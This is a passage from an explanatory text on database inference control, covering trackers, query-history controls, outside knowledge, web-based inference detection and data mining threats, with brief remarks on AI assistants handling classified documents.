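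One disadvantage is that the assistant cannot warn a LOW user that a LOW document is out of date or contains a cover story. It will repeat the cover story as fact. If it is allowed to add records, it could also create duplicates, because it cannot check which names are already in use at HIGH.

Cleared users have a different problem, because their assistant may retrieve a LOW schedule that lists medical supplies and a HIGH manifest that lists weapons for the same flight. Like the person looking for ships near Talos, the assistant has to decide whether one of them is a cover story, a mistake or a record of something else. The organisation can prevent this by marking each cover story as one in a HIGH note that also gives the true value.

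## Controls that remember what a user has seen

Keeping HIGH documents out of an assistant's input does not stop a LOW user from combining permitted answers. The totals for the nine political donors showed that a series of such answers can reveal a protected fact. Setting a minimum size for the group behind each total does not prevent this.

### Subtracting permitted totals

Suppose a company keeps a statistical database on its 100 employees. It refuses any query that matches fewer than 5 people, so that nobody can ask for the "total" pay of one person. It also refuses any query that matches more than 95, since a user could otherwise subtract the total for 99 people from the total for all 100. Costa is the only lawyer in the Leeds office. The database will not give the total pay of lawyers in Leeds, but it will answer these queries:

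| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| Number of lawyers | 12 |
| Number of lawyers outside Leeds | 11 |
| Total pay of lawyers | $1,020,000 |
| Total pay of lawyers outside Leeds | $926,000 |

The differences show that Leeds has one lawyer, who earns $94,000. The user can test other facts about Costa in a similar way. If the database records disciplinary warnings, the user can ask how many lawyers either work outside Leeds or have a warning. The answer is 12 if Costa has a warning and 11 if not.

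In a 1979 article, Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz called a condition like "lawyers outside Leeds" a tracker. They also described a general tracker, a single condition that works for many targets. Suppose 48 employees have birthdays between January and June and the other 52 have later ones. The user asks for the total pay of everyone who has an early birthday or is a lawyer in Leeds, and then for the total pay of everyone who has a late birthday or is a lawyer in Leeds. The two totals count Costa twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the plain totals for early and late birthdays leaves Costa's salary.

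Each of these queries matches about 50 people, so raising the minimum from 5 to 20 would make no difference. A minimum of 50 would stop the attack, but the database could then answer only queries that matched exactly 50 people.

To block a tracker without refusing nearly everything, the database has to compare each query with earlier ones. This is query-history control, which means deciding whether to answer a request in the light of everything the user has already been given. Researchers proposed several versions for databases that return ordinary records as well as totals:

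| Design | Input besides the new query | Check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's constraint processor | Rules and a record of released data | Do the rules now make the requested data HIGH? | Rewrite the query or remove values from the answer |
| LOCK Data Views | A list of files read for LOW users | Have LOW users seen enough to reveal HIGH data? | Raise a label |
| Threshold accounting | A limit for each sensitive collection and each user's past queries | Would the new records take the user over a limit? | Refuse the query |
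| UC Davis detector | Each user's past queries and answers | Can the answers be combined into a protected fact? | Report the inference or withhold the answer |

### Rules that depend on earlier answers

Thuraisingham and colleagues developed the constraint processor at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. A constraint here is a rule that assigns a label to data. The patent *System for multilevel secure database management using a knowledge base* lists nine kinds of constraint and illustrates many of them with a relation that holds each ship's number, name and captain.

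Suppose the owner wants to hide which captain commands which ship. An association constraint can make a ship's name and captain secret whenever they appear together. But an unclassified user can ask for ship numbers with names, then for ship numbers with captains, and match the two lists by number. A release-based constraint prevents this by making the captains secret once the database has released any ship's name at the unclassified level. When the user sends the second query, the processor rewrites it to leave the captains out.

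A less restrictive version hides only the captains of ships whose names have already been released. MITRE's software applies this version after it has assembled the answer, because it doesn't have the particular ships to compare with the record until then. It applies all the other constraints before the database produces an answer.

The constraint in the patent's example hides the captains from a user who has already seen the names, but a user who asks for the captains first can still get the names afterwards. To prevent this, the owner has to write a second constraint that hides the names from a user who has seen the captains. The processor can also use rules about the world, such as one that a ship's location implies its mission if the location is the Persian Gulf. In each case, somebody has to anticipate the inference and write a constraint or rule for it.

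A large number of constraints can slow down every query, so MITRE added an update processor that applies the simpler ones when data enters the database. According to the patent, this processor could in theory handle every kind except release-based and aggregate constraints. An aggregate constraint makes a collection secret if the collection has some property, such as containing more than ten records. Ashby and colleagues report that MITRE built a prototype on Allbase, a commercial database from Hewlett-Packard.

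LOCK Data Views was a project to build a multilevel database on LOCK, a secure computer system designed to meet the A1 criteria. The database kept history files listing which files it had read to answer queries from LOW users. Once LOW users had received enough to work out HIGH data, it could raise the label of the new result, of the file they were querying, or of the program making the query. Raising the result's label to HIGH has the same effect on a LOW user as refusing the query. Raising the file's label also takes the file away from LOW users who have never opened it. Raising the program's label is useful only if the person running it has HIGH clearance.

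In *A Data Level Database Inference Detection System*, Yip (1998) reports Teresa Lunt's objection that the history check would have to be inside the trusted computing base, the part of a system on which all its security depends, and that such a complicated check would be difficult to verify.

### Charging users for each record

The point at which a user has seen too much is easier to define when the protected information is a collection of records. In the method Motro and colleagues proposed, the owner names each sensitive collection and limits how many of its records any one user may receive. Counting the records each user received was meant to catch users who "nibble" at a collection through a series of small requests or through queries that do not look like requests for it.

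Their follow-up paper, Marks, Motro and Jajodia (1996), in *Enhancing the Controlled Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, includes a telephone book with ten entries. Five of the people in it work in building 1: Brown, Jones, Stevenson, Helmick and Sheets. Suppose the owner declares the names and telephone numbers of people in building 1 sensitive and allows each user three of the five. A user then sends four queries, each asking for names, telephone numbers and buildings:

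| People requested | People who match | New records from building 1 | User's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1, room 455 | Brown, Sheets | 2 | 2 |
| Division B | Smith, Brown, Sheets | 0 | 2 |
| Extension x1234 | Jones, Johnson, Helmick | 2 | refused, stays at 2 |
| Room 305 | Stevenson | 1 | 3 |

The request for division B does not mention building 1, but the system still checks whether the people who match it work there. Brown and Sheets do, but the user has already received their entries, so the system does not count them again. The request for extension x1234 would bring the count to 4, so the system refuses the whole request, including Johnson's entry, which is not in the collection.

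The system stores the conditions of earlier queries, such as "building 1 and room 455" and "division B", rather than a list of every record it has released. This keeps the history small even when the answers are long. For each new query, the system counts the people in the collection who match the new condition but none of the stored ones.

However, the algorithm printed in the later paper needs a correction, because it stores the condition of every query it answers, even one that returns no names. Someone could ask for the room numbers in building 1, which doesn't count towards the limit, and then receive all five names without those counting either, because they match a stored condition. To prevent this, the system should store only the conditions of queries that count towards the limit.

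The 1994 method had a different gap, which Marks and colleagues set out to close. It charged users only for queries that returned every column in the definition of the sensitive collection. Suppose the collection is the names of people in room 307 of building 1, who are Jones and Helmick. A user can obtain them in two ways without being charged:

- In a join attack, the user asks who works in building 1 and, separately, who works in any room numbered 307. Only Jones and Helmick are on both lists.
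- In a complement attack, the user asks who works in building 1, then who works in its rooms 305 and 455. Removing those people from the building's list leaves Jones and Helmick.

The improved method counts any query that returns names and might include people from the collection. In the join attack, it now counts Jones and Helmick as soon as the user asks for the list of people in building 1. This does not help if the organisation has to publish the building's staff list, because users can still combine that list with queries about the other rooms that are not counted. Marks and colleagues would then enlarge the sensitive collection to cover the whole building. If nearly everyone has a different telephone number, the system may also have to treat the number like a name.

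Marks and colleagues argue that their method gives complete protection against attacks that use queries alone. They assume a single relation whose records do not change, and queries that match only exact values. A user looking for everyone earning less than $50,000, for example, would have to query each salary below that figure separately.

A refusal can still reveal something. If a user knows that the limit is three and that two records have been counted, a refused query about extension x1234 tells them that at least two more people in building 1 use that extension. Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, study how to refuse safely when some information is missing from the database. They find that the system has to refuse more queries than seems necessary, because users may otherwise draw conclusions from which queries it refuses. Sometimes even replying that the answer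 is unknown is unsafe.

### Looking for inferences in the answers

The detector that Yip built with Karl Levitt at the University of California, Davis, does not rely on a limit or on a list of dangerous combinations. The owner only has to state which associations each user must not learn. In one of Yip's examples, Bill may not learn the salaries of managers. The database has four employees:

| Name | Job | Age | Salary |
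|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Manager | 35 | $60,000 |
| Bob | Secretary | 35 | $45,000 |
| Charles | Secretary | 40 | $40,000 |
| Denise | Manager | 45 | $65,000 |

Bill asks for Alice's job, the salaries of managers, Denise's job and age, and the salary of anyone aged 45. He never asks for a name and a salary together. The last answer contains only one record, so only one person is 45. Bill already knows that Denise is 45, so he can infer that she earns $65,000. Managers earn either $60,000 or $65,000, which leaves $60,000 for Alice.

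The detector keeps a table of what each user could know and joins two partial records when its rules establish that they describe the same person. Here it joins Denise's age to the $65,000 salary and can then complete Alice's record. Most of its six inference rules compare sets of answers to find the records they share or the records left over. After each inference, it applies the rules again until nothing new follows. It can run before the database releases an answer, or later on a batch of past queries.

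Using the data reveals channels that tools such as DISSECT cannot find in a schema. In general, the city where employees live does not determine their salary, but if Jack is the only employee who lives in Palo Alto, asking for the salary of employees there reveals what he earns. Using the data can also prevent false alarms. A schema might suggest a path from part-time employees to dental allowances because part-time employees have jobs and jobs have dental allowances. If part-time employees do not get the allowance, that path is not an inference channel.

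Yip proved that the rules are sound, meaning that every inference they report is possible, but left open whether they find every inference. The rules detect trackers, but the detector cannot process counts and totals directly, so Yip treats each one as a query that returns the underlying values. Rules for exact inference also miss a user who narrows a salary to $60,000 or $61,000, which is close enough for most purposes. Yip explored rules for approximate inference as an extension.

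The prototype was about 4,000 lines of code in the programming language Perl and ran on a Sun workstation. Yip tested it with randomly generated tables and queries. In the tests below, a user sent 500 queries, and unless the table states otherwise, the database had 1,000 records and each answer contained about 50:

| Database and queries | Average time per query |
|---|---|
| 40 columns | 8.0 seconds |
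| 80 columns | 2.4 seconds |
| 140 columns | 1.7 seconds |
| 80 columns, 10,000 records | 2.0 seconds |
| 80 columns, about 250 records in each answer | 29.2 seconds |

The detector was slowest when answers overlapped a lot, which is also when a user can infer the most. A larger database did not slow it down, because random queries were less likely to return the same records. But real employees do not query at random. People in one office may ask about the same projects and colleagues every day, so their answers could overlap far more than in most of these tests.

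The tests also involved few subtle inferences. With 40 columns, the queries retrieved 90 per cent of the values in the database, and the user could link 16.5 per cent of all the values to particular records. The detector made 2,697 inferences by matching the database's key and only 41 by any other rule. The results therefore show more about the detector's speed than about how often it would catch a clever user. Yip also had to take shortcuts, because the time needed to check every combination of past queries can grow exponentially with the number of queries, and one of these shortcuts makes the prototype miss some inferences.

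### Computing everything that follows

Brodsky, Farkas and Jajodia (2000), in *Secure Databases: Constraints, Inference Channels, and Monitoring Disclosures*, aimed for a stronger guarantee. Their Disclosure Monitor adds an inference engine to the ordinary check on labels. The engine uses the user's past and present queries and the known constraints on the data to work out everything the user could deduce. Its algorithms are sound and complete, so they find all and only the deductions that follow from this information.

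Toland, Farkas and Eastman illustrate this kind of monitor with a company where, as in Su and Ozsoyoglu's example, rank determines salary. Users may see names and salaries separately but not together. Suppose a user lists the names and ranks of everyone in the toy department, then asks what clerks earn in another department. The answer would reveal the salary of every clerk in the toy department, so the monitor rejects the second query.

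Su and Ozsoyoglu's method would classify ranks as HIGH for everyone. A monitor can leave both ranks and salaries available and refuse only a query that would complete the inference. One employee can therefore use the ranks to prepare a staff list while another uses the salaries to plan a budget.

The guarantee depends on the constraints the organisation has entered. If employees know that rank determines salary but the organisation has not entered that rule, the monitor will approve both queries. The monitor also needs a full record of what each user has received, including printed reports and answers from other systems.

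Changes to the data complicate this. If clerks get a pay rise after the user has seen their salary, the old figure no longer reveals what they earn. Toland and colleagues add a component that records such changes in the user's history, so that the monitor does not refuse queries because of outdated information. This makes more data available, but an outdated salary can still be sensitive, because someone who knows it and the usual rise can probably estimate the current salary quite well.

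### How long to keep the history

Ashby and colleagues warn that keeping and analysing query histories may be too cumbersome for practical use. The amount of data depends on how long the organisation keeps it, but deleting old entries to save space or time lets users start again with a history that omits their earlier queries.

Yip's policy language can express a rule that a user may know no more than 50 of an intelligence department's telephone numbers. If the department has 600 people and the system deletes its history after 30 days, a user can collect 50 numbers in each period and have the whole list in 360 days. The count would reset much sooner if an AI assistant kept it only within one conversation.

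Keeping a permanent history stops this, but the limit then becomes stricter the longer an employee stays. Someone who has looked up 50 numbers over ten years can never look up another, even if most of those numbers have changed. The organisation could stop counting numbers that have changed, but if the limit is meant to hide the department's size, an old entry still shows that the person listed worked in the department.

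Some organisations only review the history afterwards, looking for people who request unusually large amounts of data. Ashby and colleagues note that the threat of discovery may deter some users. But a determined person can stay below any rate that would look unusual, and in 1996 security staff often did these reviews by hand, long after the queries.

### Users who share what they find

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that users can pool what they receive, as they could when an administrator divided the data into blocks. In the telephone book with a limit of three, one user can collect Brown, Sheets and Stevenson while another collects Jones and Helmick, so together they have all five people in building 1.

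If the system counts per group, as Denning and colleagues suggested, the colleague's request for Jones and Helmick raises the group's total from three to five, and the system refuses it. MITRE's release-based constraints already work roughly like this. They depend on whether the database has released a ship's name at the unclassified level, so one user's query can hide the captains from all other users.

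Group limits also block people who have shared nothing. Suppose a group of 40 employees has a limit of 50 telephone numbers, and each employee needs two that no one else needs. The first 25 employees use up the limit, and the system refuses the other 15, although nobody has received more than two numbers. The system may also refuse a new employee's first request. One careless or hostile member could quickly use up the limit. Refusals would also give members some idea of what their colleagues had looked up.

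A higher limit would reduce these problems, but any single member could then collect more. The organisation could set a low limit for each person and a higher one for the group, though a few people could still pool their allowances. Yip suggests combining histories only for people suspected of working together, and running the detector on the combined history. Two users who take turns sending related queries might attract suspicion, for example. Most employees would be unaffected, but colluders can avoid suspicion by working weeks apart. Either way, the system has to group the right users. A group based on departments would miss two friends in different departments, and one person with two accounts might look like two unrelated users.

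If an organisation knows in advance what it will release, it can check what colluding recipients could learn without monitoring anyone. Miklau and Suciu (2004) developed a formal test of whether a published selection of data reveals anything about the answer to a confidential query, even when recipients combine what they receive. A company could apply such a test before sending different reports to two suppliers. The test would be less helpful for employees who write their own queries, since the company would have to test every query they might send.

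## Outside knowledge and the limit of inference control

A query history records what the database has given a user, but people also reason from what they already know. *Inference Attacks and Control on Database Structures* (Turkanović, Welzer Družovec and Hölbl, 2015) retells the fictional case of Jane Smith, who pays for her own genetic tests to keep them from her health insurer. The tests show a high risk of breast cancer, and her doctor schedules a mammogram every six months. The insurer receives the bills for the mammograms. It knows that doctors order regular mammograms only for patients who may develop breast cancer, so it cancels her insurance. The insurer had permission to see every bill, and none mentioned a genetic test.

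### What people reason from

The eleven kinds of information that Ashby and colleagues list are shown below, with invented examples in which a flight's destination is secret:

| Kind of information | Example | In the database? |
|---|---|---|
| Names of relations and columns | A column has the heading "cover destination" | yes |
| Constraints on the data | The database rejects any fuel load too small for the route | yes |
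| Stored values | The aircraft's range and payload | yes |
| Statistics | The week's average flight distance rises when this flight is added | yes |
| Other derived data | Landing time minus take-off time gives the length of the flight | yes |
| Presence or absence of data | This is the only flight with no destination listed | yes |
| Data that disappears or changes | The destination was visible yesterday and is blank today | yes |
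| Unrecorded meaning of the data | Staff know that mission code 7 means disaster relief | no |
| Specialist knowledge | A mechanic knows how much fuel the aircraft burns in an hour | no |
| Common knowledge | There was an earthquake in Peru this morning | no |
| Common sense | A plane full of snow ploughs is going somewhere with snow | no |

Someone who knows about the earthquake and the mission code needs only one stored value, the 7, to guess that the plane is going to Peru.

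The closed-world assumption, which Denning and many other researchers adopted, covers only the first seven rows. (In logic, the same name usually refers to a different assumption, that anything not recorded is false.) Denning's assumption makes inference a problem that software can work on, because a program can search only the facts it has. But if a tool finds no channel under this assumption, it has shown only that the database alone does not reveal the secret. Ashby and colleagues warn that real adversaries will make considerable use of the other four kinds. An assistant built on a language model will too, because it has general knowledge from its training.

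People also reason in many ways other than deduction. The survey lists induction from examples, analogy, rules of thumb, association, statistical inference, and inferring that something exists because a record mentions it. A clerk uses induction when he notices that a crew's last five flights went to Alaska and expects the sixth to go there too, though no rule in the database requires it.

Woodall and Brereton sorted the 127 inference strategies they found into eleven categories. They described each strategy without the details of its original system, which should make it feasible to assess how well information systems in general resist inference. The strategies could make a useful checklist, but a system that passed all 127 checks might still be vulnerable to an unpublished method.

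Ashby and colleagues, citing Binns, conclude that a general solution is impossible because no system can account for all outside knowledge and human reasoning. Researchers can therefore solve only restricted versions of the problem. Nearly twenty years later, Turkanović and colleagues still called a general solution highly difficult, but reported that organisations were using solutions designed for particular fields.

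### Thuraisingham's proof

Even a complete list of what users know would not make the general problem solvable. Sandhu's *Report on the Computer Security Foundations Workshop III* (1991) describes a paper that Thuraisingham presented in June 1990. The paper used recursion theory, the study of what computers can and cannot calculate, to prove that the question of whether a database is insecure is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every database in a finite time.

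Sandhu was not surprised by the result and said there were any number of ways to prove it. One way uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a database's LOW data describes the starting state of some program, and its LOW rules state how each state leads to the next. Another LOW rule states that if the program stops, the flight is going to Peru. LOW users can then prove the destination if and only if the program stops. A tool that could always tell whether such a database was secure would also solve the halting problem, so no such tool can exist.

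This argument assumes rules general enough to describe any computer program, proofs of unlimited length, and a single tool that works on every database. Few personnel databases contain such rules, and without them the problem can become solvable, as it is for propositional logic and for the constraints that the Disclosure Monitor uses. *Inference Detection in Database Systems* calls the general inference problem NP-complete, giving as an example whether two logical expressions are equivalent. That description fits these narrower versions, which a computer can always solve, though it may take far too long.

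Thuraisingham recalls in *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties* that methods for particular types of inference, such as those that use security constraints, followed this proof. For most organisations, the lack of outside knowledge is probably the greater obstacle. A computer could check the inference about Peru almost instantly if someone had entered the meaning of the mission code and the news of the earthquake.

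### Ruling out a chain without knowing its steps

In 1994 Marks proposed a way to rule out some inferences without collecting any outside knowledge. Suppose a company's database holds these records:

| Employee (LOW) | Building (LOW) | Project (HIGH) |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | North | Falcon |
| Baker | North | Falcon |
| Costa | South | Falcon |
| Davis | South | Heron |

Everyone in the North building works on Falcon. Logicians call this a material implication, which holds as long as no record contradicts it, whatever the reason. The pattern may be a coincidence, or it may have a reason that isn't recorded in the database. A user might know, for instance, that North has the company's only wind tunnel and that everyone who works near it is on Falcon. The records don't show which is the case, so the database can't guarantee that LOW users are unable to infer the project from the building.

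The South building is different because Davis works there and is on Heron, so no chain of true outside rules can lead from South to Falcon. For example, if everyone in South were an engineer and every engineer worked on Falcon, Davis would be on Falcon, so at least one of those rules must be false. The same reasoning applies to any other chain, however long. The designer can therefore rule out every sound chain from this one record, without knowing what the steps might be.

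The argument is correct if the rules are exact and the database holds both the starting fact and the conclusion of the chain. Marks stated the second condition as a limit on what a database can control. Even within these limits, the argument gives little protection to individuals. Costa works on Falcon, so "if the employee is Costa, the project is Falcon" holds, and the database can offer no assurance about Costa. A user who knows that Costa has a pass for the wind tunnel could work out the project, and the record for Davis does not rule this out, because the database does not hold the fact about Costa's pass. The more LOW columns a designer combines, the more often they match only one person, and then every true statement about that person is an implication.

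The designer has to test particular values as well as whole columns. *Inference Detection in Database Systems* points out that vice-presidents can earn different amounts, so job title may not determine salary in general, but it may still determine salary in lower-ranking jobs. If the designer tested only the whole columns, the differences among vice-presidents would make clerks' salaries appear safe, even if they could be inferred from the job title.

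More seriously, the test ignores rules that are usually but not always right. Suppose 20 people work in a building, and 19 of them are on Falcon. Because of the twentieth person, there is no sound chain from the building to Falcon, but a user who guesses that someone in the building is on Falcon will be right 19 times in 20. If all 20 were on Falcon, the company could pass the test by moving one of them to another project, but this would hardly protect the other 19.

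Chang and Moskowitz, in *A Study of Inference Problems in Distributed Databases*, give a medical example of such an inference. Their database shows whether each of 20 patients has had hepatitis, depression or a blood transfusion, but hides whether they have AIDS. They assume that a LOW user knows from earlier studies how AIDS is related to the other three. Using this knowledge and the visible columns, Chang and Moskowitz restored 16 of the 20 hidden values correctly, which they considered an unacceptable leak. How much the visible columns contributed depends on how many patients had AIDS. If 14 did not, someone who answered "no" for every patient would have been right 14 times without looking at any records.

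Marks's test also cannot protect a secret that the database does not hold. Jane Smith's insurer has her bills but no genetic test results, so it has no records that could contradict a rule connecting the two. The results of Marks's test can also change with the data. If Davis left the company, everyone remaining in the South building would be on Falcon, and the assurance about that building would no longer hold.

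### Searching the web for what people know

Staddon, Golle and Zimny took the opposite approach in *Web-Based Inference Detection* (2007) and used the web as a stand-in for public knowledge. One of their examples is a biography that the FBI released after removing the subject's name. It still contained words such as "Saudi", "magnate" and "half-brother". When those three words were entered into Google, every result on the first page was related to Osama bin Laden's family.

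They define the problem for any collection of documents. Let C be the documents that an organisation plans to release, R the documents that are already public, and K(X) everything that follows from a collection X. The new inferences are then:

Diff(C, R) = K(C ∪ R) − (K(C) ∪ K(R))

In words, these are the conclusions that people can draw from both collections together but from neither alone. The identity of the person in the biography is one, because the biography does not name him and the web pages do not mention the biography. Nobody can calculate K for real documents, so Staddon and colleagues approximate it with keywords:

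1. Software selects the document's most characteristic words. It scores each word by counting how often it occurs in the document and dividing by the number of documents in a general collection that contain it.
2. It searches the web for combinations of these words.
3. It selects the most characteristic words from the pages it finds and compares them with a list of sensitive words.
4. If there is a match, it reports the combination to a person, who decides whether the inference is real.

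The first experiment used Wikipedia biographies of 234 people from California and 106 from Illinois. The software removed each person's name, chose 20 keywords, and searched for the top keyword, the top two, and so on up to all 20. It counted a person as identified if one of the first three results, excluding Wikipedia, contained their name. Ten or fewer keywords were enough for almost everyone. The names of associates could matter as much as a person's own characteristics. A search for "nfl nicole goldman francisco pro" led to O. J. Simpson, but when the researchers left out "nicole" and "goldman", no result on the first page mentioned him.

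These results probably overstate the risk for ordinary people, who have far less written about them than people with Wikipedia biographies. Some of the search results were also copies of the pages that the keywords came from. The software also knew which name to look for, whereas someone trying to identify an anonymous author might find dozens of names on the same pages. This last point matters less for a warning system, because the document's owner normally knows whose identity it should hide.

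The second experiment tested whether words in a medical record could reveal a sensitive condition. The researchers took 30 keywords from Wikipedia's article on sexually transmitted diseases and 30 from its article on alcoholism. They searched for every pair within each set and checked whether the first result contained a word from a list for that condition. For comparison, they did the same with sets of 30 general medical terms:

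| Source of the 30 words | Condition | Pairs with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | Sexually transmitted diseases | 306 of 435 (70%) |
| General medical terms | Sexually transmitted diseases | 108 of 435 (25%) |
| Wikipedia article | Alcoholism | 208 of 435 (48%) |
| General medical terms | Alcoholism | 41 of 435 (9%) |

The difference is large, but many of the keywords were obviously sensitive. The alcoholism set included "alcoholism", "alcohol", "alcoholic" and "alcoholics", and 110 of the 435 pairs contain at least one of these. Even if all 110 produced a match, 98 of the other 325 pairs (30 per cent) also did, which is still about three times the rate for general medical terms. The more useful finds were words such as "naltrexone" and "acamprosate", the names of drugs for treating alcoholism that a person editing medical records might not recognise.

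Many matches were also meaningless. The researchers checked the matches that general medical terms had produced for sexually transmitted diseases and found no real connections. Most of the pages were lists of medical terms. Some words from the Wikipedia article, such as "transmit" and "infected", suggest so many diseases that removing them from every record would make little sense.

Staddon and colleagues then used the method to edit the bin Laden biography further. They first removed place names, dates near 11 September 2001 and the titles of cited articles. They then searched for pairs of keywords, then groups of three, four and five, and reviewed the results by hand after each round. Based on these searches, they removed "magnate", the numbers 50, 52 and 54, which referred to his many siblings, and words about groups condemning him. For groups of four, only 7 per cent of the links the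 software reported were valid, and groups of five produced none.

But the edited biography still contained the statement that its subject might be one of 20 children. Several of bin Laden's relatives lived in Boston, and the software also recommended removing the city's name, although it appeared only in the newspaper title "Boston Globe". Anyone could probably fill in the blank before "Globe". Staddon and colleagues recommended the method only as an aid to a human editor.

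An editor can check any dangerous combination that a search finds, but an empty result does not show that a document is safe. Colleagues may know things that nobody has put online, and new pages may appear after the release. Each search also sends words from an unreleased document to a search company, which may be unacceptable if the document is secret. Klein's proposal to test planned releases with language models is a newer version of the same idea.

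### What an organisation can still promise

An organisation can specify which outside knowledge its guarantee covers. For example, it might guarantee that a user who reads only the LOW relations and knows a given list of 40 facts and rules cannot deduce which project any employee works on. To check this for Costa, the designer can look for two possible databases that both fit the LOW data and the list but put Costa on different projects. If both exist, the user cannot deduce Costa's project.

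The Fact Model, which Ashby and colleagues attribute to Cordingley and Sowerbutts, supports this kind of guarantee. The designer writes down the facts, the constraints and the ways facts combine, then labels the facts so that anything a user can infer from facts at or below a given level is also at or below that level. Miklau and Suciu (2006) extended their test of published data to recipients with prior knowledge and added ways to measure partial disclosures.

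With exact deduction, a guarantee against a user who knows every fact on a list also covers anyone who knows only some of them. If the designer is unsure whether users know a fact, adding it to the list is safe, although this may mean hiding more data. Turkanović and colleagues advise database owners to assume that an adversary knows the field extremely well.

Knowing more can also weaken a probable inference. Chang and Moskowitz point out that low thyroid function can cause depression. Someone who learns that a depressed patient has this condition has less reason to suspect AIDS than someone who knows only about the depression. The designer therefore cannot rely on checking only the best-informed user, because someone who knows less may have stronger grounds for the inference.

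The strictest limit on probable inference is what Chang and Moskowitz call perfect noninference, in which seeing the LOW data does not change the probability of any secret. If a patient had a 2 per cent chance of having AIDS before the release, the chance must still be 2 per cent afterwards. Chang and Moskowitz think this is unlikely to be achievable in practice, and aim instead to weaken the inference without making the data much less useful. They replace a few harmless values with question marks, choosing those that weaken the inference most, and limit how far this may change a statistical measure of the released data. In their example, they hide four values and set the limit at 5 per cent.

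Ashby and colleagues also recommend aiming for an acceptable level of risk without spending too much money, losing too many functions or slowing work too much. The organisation has to estimate how likely someone is to use an inference channel, which depends on who receives the data. A hospital clerk who processes thousands of mammogram bills has little reason to wonder about Jane Smith, but an insurer can save money by working out which of its customers are likely to become ill.

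## Data mining as an inference threat in the 1990s

Jane Smith's insurer already knew why doctors order regular mammograms. Someone who did not know could still have found the connection by using software to search enough patients' records for patterns. Such a search is called data mining. For instance, a mining program might report that people who buy skim milk also tend to buy a certain brand of paper.

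Such a rule usually comes with two figures, support and confidence. Support is the share of all records that match both halves of the rule. Confidence is the share of records matching the first half that also match the second. Suppose a shop has 10,000 receipts, of which 1,000 include skim milk, and 250 of those also include the paper. The rule then has a support of 2.5 per cent and a confidence of 25 per cent.

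Most earlier detection tools would have ignored a rule that fails three times out of four. Clifton and Marks (1996) pointed out that such a rule could still cause commercial harm. If 25 per cent of skim-milk buyers buy that paper, compared with only 5 per cent of all shoppers, they are five times as likely to buy it, which is enough to help someone plan an advertising campaign.

Data mining also changed the defender's position. DISSECT compared LOW paths with a link that someone had labelled HIGH, and MITRE's processor applied constraints that someone had written. But a mining program can report a rule that nobody had thought of, so nobody could have written a constraint against it. Hinke and Delugach had listed secret rules last among their seven targets, but Clifton notes in *Using Sample Size to Limit Exposure to Data Mining* (2000) that researchers had paid such rules much less attention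 than the other six. Thuraisingham adds that users once had to reason quite skilfully to deduce secrets from query results, whereas even naive users can run a mining tool.

### The supermarket and the paper supplier

In Clifton and Marks's main example, a supermarket chain called BigMart is negotiating with a paper company called Dedtrees. Dedtrees offers a lower price in return for access to BigMart's customer purchase records, which it says will help it time production and deliveries, and BigMart accepts.

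Dedtrees then mines the records. It finds that people who buy cold remedies later buy facial tissue, so it can stock the shelves in advance, which helps both companies. It also finds that people who buy skim milk tend to buy paper made by a competitor, Green. Dedtrees starts offering shoppers a coupon for 50 cents off skim milk when they buy Dedtrees products. Green loses sales and raises its prices to BigMart. Dedtrees now has less competition, so it won't offer BigMart as low a price at the next negotiation, and BigMart starts losing business to chains that got a better deal from Green.

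Dedtrees used only records it had permission to read, and no single receipt was worth hiding. BigMart could not sensibly have banned mining, because it wanted benefits like the tissue forecast from the deal. Clifton and Marks concluded that the danger came from the combination of tools and data, and suggested, as ideas for further work, ways to share data without allowing harmful mining.

One idea was to limit how much data each recipient gets, using controls like the record counts that Motro and colleagues had proposed. But Clifton and Marks acknowledged that nobody knew how much data was too much. Another idea was to assign identifiers at random. If a company numbers its telephones by location in a building, someone who notices that one project's members have similar numbers can guess who works together on other projects. Random numbers prevent this and work just as well for making calls.

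BigMart could also release less accurate data. Clifton and Marks suggested specifying how correct the released data had to be, then adding selected errors or out-of-date values within that limit. Randomly changing 1 per cent of the receipts would hardly affect the link between skim milk and Green paper, so BigMart would have to aim the errors at particular patterns, which is difficult without knowing which patterns matter.

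A related idea was to study how mining programs identify interesting rules. The owner could then publish data with no interesting rules, or with false ones that hide the real ones. The false rules would share some of the problems of cover stories. Dedtrees might plan its deliveries around a false rule, for example, and leave BigMart short of tissue.

### Secret patterns and secret records

Clifton and Marks described their problem as the opposite of the one in statistical databases:

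| | Statistical database | BigMart's records |
|---|---|---|
| What users may see | Totals and averages | Individual purchases |
| What must stay secret | Any one person's record | A general pattern |
| Effect of adding more people | Each person is harder to pick out | The pattern is easier to establish |

Methods that hide individuals therefore do little to protect BigMart. Even if BigMart removed every customer's name from the receipts, Dedtrees would still find the link between skim milk and Green paper.

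Differential privacy, a later and much stronger method, has the same limitation. It adds random noise to answers so that adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more protection. For a count of people, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10 people if ε is 0.1. If 2,500 of 10,000 skim-milk buyers also buy Green paper, the reported count would almost always be within 50 of the true one, so Dedtrees would learn that the share was between 24.5 and 25.5 per cent.

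Differential privacy should work this way, since its purpose is to let people study a population without exposing its members. According to a textbook on the eCampusOntario site, differential privacy offers limited protection against property inference, in which an attacker learns a general characteristic of the data. Hiding BigMart's pattern would require noise large enough to cover many hundreds of shoppers, and similar noise in the other totals would make them much less useful for planning deliveries.

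Clifton and Marks nevertheless saw disclosure control in statistical databases as a good model, because it had a strong notion of how much disclosure was too much. Clifton later looked for an equivalent limit for patterns found by data mining.

### Samples too small to learn from

In Clifton's example, an air force wants to hide which base supports a secret aircraft, but lets LOW users see what every base orders. If the aircraft needed a part that no other aircraft used, an order for that part would reveal it, and earlier tools could find such a channel. Suppose instead that the aircraft just uses a lot of fuel. An adversary knows that bases X and Y support it and that A and B do not:

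| Base | Supports the aircraft | All 11 orders | A sample of 8 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | yes | 2 fuel | 2 fuel |
| Y | yes | 1 fuel | none |
| A | no | 1 fuel, 2 food | 1 fuel |
| B | no | 1 fuel, 2 food | 1 fuel, 2 food |
| Secret base | yes (secret) | 2 fuel | 2 fuel |

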